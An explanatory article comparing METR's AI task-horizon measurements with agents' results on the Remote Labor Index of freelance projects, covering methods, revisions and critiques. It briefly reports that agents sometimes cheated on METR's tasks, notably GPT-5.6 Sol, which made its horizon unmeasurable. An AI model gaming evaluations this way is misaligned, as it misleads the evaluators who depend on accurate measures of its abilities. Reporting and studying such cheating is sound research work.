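# Why AI agents' task horizons grow faster than their results on realistic projects suggest, and when the two should meet

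## Two measurements that seem to disagree

An AI agent's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs for the same task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The best agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them.

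Agents seemed close to doing an afternoon's work on one test and close to useless on the other. Forecasts of when AI will do paid work unsupervised depend heavily on which result one trusts, and people who follow the field have drawn opposite conclusions.

### Agents, task length and reliability

An agent is an AI model with tools and a program, usually called a scaffold, that lets it act over many steps without a person's help. Given some files and an instruction, it might run code, read the error message, change a line and try again, until it submits a result or reaches a limit on time or computation. Results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Mazeika and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with two different scaffolds, and it produced acceptable work on 1.7 percent of the projects with one and 0.8 percent with the other.

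Kwa and colleagues express difficulty in human working time because ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, yield only a percentage of tasks solved. Nobody can compare 70 percent on one benchmark with 30 percent on another without knowing how hard each is, and the best models soon score near the top of any single benchmark, which then no longer distinguishes them. Kwa and colleagues wanted one scale that could measure both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do almost nothing, and the models of 2025. A task at the bottom of their scale, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a human three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the programmer must infer the rules from examples, and reworking a program that tests trading strategies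 to run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

Human time is a useful scale for these tasks because it is strongly related to how hard agents find them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, reports that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take humans under four minutes, but less than one time in ten on tasks that take more than about four hours. METR's explanation is that agents usually have the skill for each step but struggle with long sequences of steps.

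A task's length is the time it would take a human professional, not the time the AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. The professional has about five years' experience but no more context for the task than a new hire or an outside contractor would have. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system is a long task when each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

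An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. METR runs each agent on each task several times because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. The reliability level is the success rate required for an agent to count as able to do tasks of a given length. The 50-percent horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80-percent horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR put the 50-percent horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes but the 80-percent horizon at only about half an hour.

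"Half the time" is also an average over tasks that differ a lot, so a model with a horizon of about two hours can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5 had a 50-percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

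### The puzzle in autumn 2025

At the end of November 2025, the longest horizon METR had published was 2 hours 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On December 19, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. METR (2026) gave a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the original paper's main authors could not tell whether the true figure was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half. When METR (2026) repeated the estimate with a larger set of tasks, it rose 11 percent, to a little over five hours. That is more than half a working day, and companies pay for software jobs of that size.

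The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work, including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work of a professional, who also reported how long it took. The median time was 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

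Manus, a commercial agent, came first with an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or about six projects. It earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 each scored 2.1 percent. Opus 4.5 came out too late for this first round, but GPT-5 was run on both tests and had a horizon above two hours and an automation rate of 1.7 percent. The contrast therefore does not come from comparing strong models on one test with weak models on the other.

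A horizon describes an agent's performance on the tasks METR used to measure it. These tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all five-hour jobs, or a smaller but respectable share of eleven-hour ones. Another five-hour job may be far harder for the agent for reasons unrelated to its length.

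One can roughly estimate the size of the error. GPT-5's 80-percent horizon was 26 minutes. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through that point and the 50-percent horizon, gives a success rate of about one in five at 11.5 hours, the median length of the projects. GPT-5 completed about one in sixty. The projects' length therefore explains some of the shortfall, but a factor of about twelve remains. The estimate is crude because it extends the curve to lengths for which METR has few tasks, and because it treats hours that freelancers reported for their own work as equivalent to hours METR recorded from people new to a task.

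There is also evidence that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models less well outside METR's tasks. OpenAI found that in SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and METR has no explanation for the result.

### Why the two results divide opinion

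People who expect fast progress tend to cite the horizon trend, which is simple, covers six years and is easy to extrapolate. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated it to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best for extrapolating to very capable AI. The critical essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes the benchmark as the main input to the timelines forecast of *AI 2027*, the group's widely read scenario. Forecasters who rely on the trend have sometimes found it too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports guessing in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated roughly 12 hours for the next Anthropic model, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

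Sceptics could cite the project results. Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) took the 2.5 percent as a sign that office automation was further off than the hype suggested. Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find* quotes Jason Hausenloy, one of the index's researchers, as saying that the models of the time were "not close" to automating real jobs. Everyday experience with agents also supported this view. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

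Some critics dispute the trend itself. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, compares extending the curve to assuming that a baby who doubled its weight in four months will keep doubling it until college. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the measurements are too poor to extend at all. METR timed only a few people per task, he says, recruited them largely through its staff's professional contacts, and paid them by the hour, which gave most of them a reason to be slow. If the human times are too long, so are the horizons. The doubling time would not change if the times were too long by the same factor for every task, but Witkin argues that the error is probably larger for long tasks, which would mean the growth is overstated too.

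Both research teams describe their results more carefully than many people who quote them. In the post that announced the trend, METR wrote that the best agents could not carry out substantive projects by themselves or reliably handle even fairly low-skill work such as remote executive assistance. Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare agents with one another as well as with the professionals, and found that newer models were steadily getting closer to acceptable work, even on projects that no agent had completed.

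That second observation has held up better than the headline result. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a top automation rate of 16.1 percent by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2. The argument from the 2.5 percent that agents could not do whole projects therefore applied only to autumn 2025. The remaining questions are why the two measurements were so far apart and whether the gap is closing.

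### A fixed delay or slower progress

Several explanations are possible, and they could all be true. An agent that succeeds half the time is far less reliable than a client needs. Real work is also messier than test tasks, because the goal may be unclear, conditions may change partway through, and the work often depends on background knowledge that nobody wrote down. Much of it requires abilities that software tasks barely test, such as checking by eye whether a three-dimensional model of a house looks the same from every side. Finally, a program can score a test task automatically, but a person has to judge whether a project is usable as delivered, and that person may reject work that would pass the automatic checks.

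Each of these could make realistic work harder by a constant factor, or by a factor that grows as the tasks get longer and the models improve. For forecasting, this difference matters more than the size of the gap on any one date. Suppose an agent has a 50-percent horizon of five hours on test tasks and half an hour on realistic ones, a tenfold gap. If both horizons double every seven months, the realistic one reaches five hours in just under two years. The gap is still tenfold, and its only effect is a delay. If the realistic horizon doubles only every fourteen months, it takes almost four years to reach five hours. By then the test horizon is 500 hours and the gap is a hundredfold. When the gap is constant, faster growth shortens the delay. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated for models since 2023, a constant tenfold gap means a delay of about fourteen months.

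There is some early evidence for the delay. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness and found that agents did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar rate on both halves. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compared automatic scoring with human review of the same code, raised the possibility that agents were improving at documentation and code quality about as fast as at getting the code to work, but from a lower starting point.

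The opposing worry is that much of the recent progress may come from training on tasks that a program can check, and so might carry over only weakly to work that needs judgment. Developers use such training heavily, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A year after the first project scores, the question was still open. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's November 2026 update. In one of its tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

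The 2.5 percent score alone is consistent with either possibility. The rise to 41.3 percent in about a year is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that agents were barely improving at realistic work. But the automation rate is a share of projects, so it need not move together with the horizon, which is a length of time. If many projects are just beyond what agents can do, a modest improvement in the agents would raise the automation rate sharply.

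## How task horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs a set of tasks, the time each one takes a human, and a record of which ones the agent completes. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. All of these steps affect the estimate, especially for the newest models.

### The tasks and the human times

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 were software tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take humans between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Models from before 2023 could do almost none of these tasks, so the researchers wrote 66 shorter ones, each a single step of a programmer's work that takes between one and 30 seconds.

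A program scores every task, either as pass or fail or as a number, such as how fast a piece of code runs. The researchers converted the numerical scores to pass or fail by setting a threshold. For HCAST, the threshold was the target that the human participants had tried to reach, and for RE-Bench it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent therefore passes these tasks only if its result is about as good as a skilled person's.

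The human times come from more than 800 timed attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable measurement.

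In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR has since described a procedure with six attempts. Its staff first try a new model on a small, separate group of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical faults. Then they run the agent on the main set, limiting its time and the amount of text it can process. Software and staff search the records for attempts in which the agent may have cheated, and several people decide whether to change the scores for those attempts. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

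### The success curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls with task length along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, and t is the time the task takes a human. The agent's 50-percent horizon is h, because when t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The agent's exponent β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a high β, the agent completes nearly all tasks below its horizon and almost none above it, while with a low β, its success rate declines gradually.

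In its original results, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes and an 80-percent horizon of 26 minutes. A β of about 0.83 fits both figures. For a one-hour task, t/h is 60/137, or 0.44. Raised to the power 0.83, this gives 0.50, so p is 1/1.50, or about 67 percent. The term (t/h)^β is the expected number of failures per success, here one for every two successes. Doubling the task's length multiplies that number by 2^0.83, or about 1.8, so the predicted success rate is about 53 percent at two hours and just under 40 percent at four.

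For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the model's results most probable. Some tasks are variants of one another, and METR reduces their influence by weighting each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

The formula makes the strong assumption that only ratios of task length matter, so going from three minutes to 30 must add exactly as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. The fit also uses every task, so an agent's mistakes on one-minute tasks can change its estimated horizon even when that horizon is many hours long.

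### Growth from 2019 to early 2025

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for the twelve leading models of the period. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

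The interval comes from repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time randomly resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the agents' attempts. It shows how much the result might change with a different sample of similar tasks. It doesn't account for errors in how long the tasks take humans, or for the possibility that another kind of work would show a different trend.

METR's researchers trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. If they happened to pick tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would change little. Exponential growth also fitted the data much better than the linear and hyperbolic alternatives METR tried. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. If anything, growth was already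 speeding up, since o3's horizon was further above the long-run trend than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006).

Some of the improvement shows up in how agents fail. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a model that OpenAI released a year later. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, its most common problem. The counts are not strictly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but they suggest that agents had become much better at changing course after a mistake.

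METR's researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of repairs to open-source software. Growth there was exponential too, but the doubling time was only about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days measured on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The human times on SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and the researchers suspect that they are too short, particularly for the easier repairs. If so, the benchmark makes early models look worse than they were and growth look faster.

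### Revisions in 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite with one of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, mostly recent ones. The table below shows some of the old and new estimates.

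| Model | Original suite | Larger suite | 95 percent interval, larger suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | +29% |
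| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | +11% |

The larger suite lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that calculation used the old values for the first three models.

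Both calculations used largely the same models, so the doubling time fell by a fifth mainly because the tasks changed. The 131-day figure therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks and shouldn't be treated as fixed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Switching to different testing software accounted for only a small part of the change.

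METR corrected a separate mistake in March. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. The correction cut the 50-percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less, according to a 2026 research note from METR. The January values in the table predate the correction.

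For the update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks to the suite, as well as some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, although models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

### Why single horizons became unreliable

The longest task in METR's January suite takes a human about 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The larger suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people successfully on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates.

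Measuring an agent's horizon requires both tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Once an agent solves many of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall to one half. METR's method then produces a wide confidence interval, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Cotra gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of almost sixteen months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

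METR's research note gives two examples of this sensitivity. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate had risen from zero to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

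In the other example, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a human less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes in the data and fitted the curve again, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it can fit a few failures there only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

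In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Using those tasks, it might be hard to tell a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a true horizon of 60.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated on some attempts. METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The upper figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the January suite, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Neither number is safe to use on its own as a measure of what the model could do.

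Timing people on longer tasks, the obvious remedy, is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR usually wants several attempts at each task, and some will fail. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to attempt one. Estimating the times instead costs much less, but it makes the scale less certain at the task lengths needed to measure the newest models.

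### How well the trend holds up

Human times are uncertain even for the shorter tasks. The METR research note compares repeated attempts at the same task and finds that about 80 percent of individual times are within a factor of three of the task's true length. Researchers' estimates are a little worse, with 80 percent within a factor of four. Some tasks will be listed among the longest because someone overestimated their length, which tends to lengthen the measured horizons of the strongest models. The note suggests that correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30 percent, with a plausible range of zero to 60 percent.

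*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how these errors affect the final results, allowing for the small number of attempts at many tasks, the failed attempts and the task lengths that were only estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error that large would shift the date models reached any given horizon by about five months.

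METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average task times, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took these failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. This suggests that METR's human times are too short, while Witkin objects that they are too long. Both errors could be present, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

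Errors can distort the doubling time mainly when they change with task length. Witkin, for example, suspects that the lengths of the longest tasks are the most overestimated. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though METR's published data are not enough to tell. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. The stability of the doubling time is therefore good evidence against many kinds of error, but not against those that change with task length.

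Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that equal ratios of length always mean equal increases in difficulty. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data instead. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

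Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, on all twelve measures they used. The biggest corrections were to models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. GPT-4 was in this range in 2023, so horizons may have grown rapidly after it partly because extra minutes added little difficulty to tasks of this length.

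The flat stretch cannot explain the later growth, because o1 was already above it in December 2024, with a horizon of 40 minutes by Lee's figures. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which is a little over four doublings, or one about every 100 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was still about 140 days. The comparison is rough, since it uses only two models and o1's own figure is uncertain, but both doubling times are well below the original 207 days.

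Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how capable models are than of how long a task they can do. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with length in the same way for longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again, which would let models' horizons grow quickly, or it could rise steeply, which would slow their growth.

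## What tests of whole projects have found

METR's curve is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for agents, which does not hold for the different kind of work in the Remote Labor Index. The index's 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, most of which produces something for a client to look at or listen to. The largest categories include video and animation, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, audio, architecture and game development, and there is also some data analysis and web development. One project calls for 3D models of a pair of earbuds and five short clips that show their features. Another calls for an interactive dashboard for exploring why some countries score higher than others in happiness surveys.

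### Choosing and judging the projects

Most of the projects came from 358 experienced freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited through Upwork, an online marketplace. The researchers paid an average of $41 for each example of past work and discarded more than half of the 550 they first collected. The freelancers had originally charged an average of $633, but the median was $200. Hours were just as uneven, with a few projects taking far longer than the rest, up to 450 hours. The average time was close to that of 275 jobs the researchers sampled from Upwork, so the projects are about as long as ordinary freelance work.

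They are less typical in other ways. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether it succeeded, such as improving a website's search ranking. Those exclusions probably make the index easier than freelancing in general. But the researchers also left out software that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser, and content writing, because AI could already do many such jobs. Programming and writing are two of the things agents do best, so these exclusions probably make the index harder. The automation rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all remote work that agents can do, and it could be too high or too low.

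Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. In early trials, the researchers found that work could meet every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional, so they ask evaluators for a single overall verdict. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, evaluators forgive similar ones in the agent's. They could spend up to 20 minutes on a project but took 11 on average, partly because they could stop once they found a fatal flaw.

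Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but two people who each rejected 97 percent of the work at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. The other checks are more convincing. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two researchers rechecked 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

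Human judging is slow and expensive, so the organisers tried to automate it. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July 2026 update from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the data company Scale AI, describes an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The organisers adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3 percent. They then tried it on two newer models. It accepted 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 6.3 percent accepted by people, and 18.8 percent of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3 percent.

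The judge did rank the agents in roughly the right order. Its weakness, according to the Center for AI Safety, is that it has to inspect the work by operating professional software, which agents do poorly. In an interior design project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which only someone who opened the model would notice.

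### How agents failed in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written explanations from about 400 evaluations to find out why evaluators had rejected so much of the first round's work. Poor quality affected 45.6 percent of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts 35.7 percent, corrupt or unusable files 17.6 percent, and inconsistencies between files 14.8 percent. A deliverable could have several of these problems.

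Many of the faults were obvious. Agents submitted an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes, childlike drawings made of simple shapes, and floor plans that did not match the client's sketches. In some architecture projects, the house's appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially when checking means looking at a design from several angles or playing a game.

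The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and advertisements, and wrote good reports and code for interactive charts. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating something new from a simple prompt but bad at complex editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. That pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the best agent completed only six projects, too few to calculate a meaningful success rate for each field.

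By July 2026, the faults in the best work had become subtler. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model, produced a much better design than earlier agents had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples and considered none of them good enough to accept.

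### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

The table below shows how the scores changed over thirteen months. The results up to July come from the organisers, and the November results come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest model. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| Date of report | Agent's model or product | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
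|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

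Both organisers now give Fable 5 a score of 15.8 percent, slightly below the 16.1 percent that the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported on July 6. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the earlier figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would still have been 14.6 percent. The 15.8 percent figure probably includes the missing projects and is the better one to use.

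Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, has no confidence intervals for these scores, but treating the projects as a random sample of similar work gives approximate ones. Six successes out of 240 are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 5 percent, so the order of the agents in the first round means very little. For Fable 5.2, the same calculation gives roughly 35 to 48 percent. Fable 5.1 completed fewer than half as many projects as Fable 5.2, and chance cannot explain that difference.

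Progress was uneven. The best score barely moved in the first four months, then nearly quadrupled by July. Only one model reached 41.3 percent, and the next best in Anthropic's table completed about half as many projects. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. The Decoder points out that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25 percent, behind several older systems.

### Better software and larger budgets

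The agents of 2026 had a better set-up as well as better models. In the first round, the scaffold for operating a desktop computer stopped after an hour by default. Across all the agents, each deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to generate, although the limit was $30. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that this first set-up probably made the models look weaker than they were. Little of the software needed for the projects was installed, and standard programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux system the agents used. Agents working from the command line had to rely on a separate video generator that often garbled text, and its mistakes appeared in their work.

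By the time the organisers tested Claude Opus 4.5, they had fixed some of these problems by installing more software and allowing much more time. Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75 percent. Sonnet 4.5, a slightly older Anthropic model, had scored 2.1 percent in the original set-up. Even if the improved conditions caused the whole difference, they added just four projects.

The July tests went further, giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. The organisers ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers, and added the ability to click and type in graphical programs. They also added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, compared them with the brief and asked for changes. The first agent kept revising until the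 critic approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it did not say by how much.

Running an older model in the new set-up would show how much the conditions matter, but the July results cover only new models. Comparing those models helps a little. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also cost more per unit of text, and the organisers set both limits high enough for most projects to finish. The difference in their scores is therefore mainly due to the model.

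It is unclear whether Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the models compared in the last jump, worked under the same conditions, because Anthropic lists them side by side without stating a budget or naming the scaffold. Anthropic does specify that Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, which is not its highest setting, so the score doesn't come from letting the model reason for as long as possible. The evidence suggests that better conditions contributed a few percentage points to the rise up to July, and probably much less than the models did to the rise since then. Stronger models may also gain more than weak ones from a critic or a bigger budget, in which case the effects of models and conditions cannot be fully separated.

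Larger budgets also affect whether an agent is worth using. The $150 limit for Fable 5 is not far below the projects' median price of $200. If an agent spends the full $150 on a job a freelancer would do for $100, the client overpays by $50 even if the work is good.

### Longer projects were not harder

Once agents were completing enough projects, the organisers checked whether longer projects were harder. They grouped the projects by the hours the freelancers had reported and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The success rate did not fall with length and, if anything, rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to estimate task horizons from the index and continues to report the automation rate.

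The reason seems to be the variety of the work. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, and a person can test a fast-moving game by playing it. Current agents can do neither, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham found that, in the ten public projects, many of the hours went into fiddly details. The earbud models and animations took 60 hours, and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments took 30. Such details take people a long time but don't necessarily require the long, connected reasoning that makes METR's eight-hour tasks hard.

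Inaccurate times could also hide a relationship. The freelancers estimated their own hours, often in round numbers, and Mazeika and colleagues had times for only 84 percent of the projects. But the reported hours correlate strongly with price (0.785 on logarithmic scales), so they are not just noise. The analysis also pools very different fields, which is a more serious limitation. Length could still matter within architecture or animation if the fields with the longest projects happen to be easier for agents.

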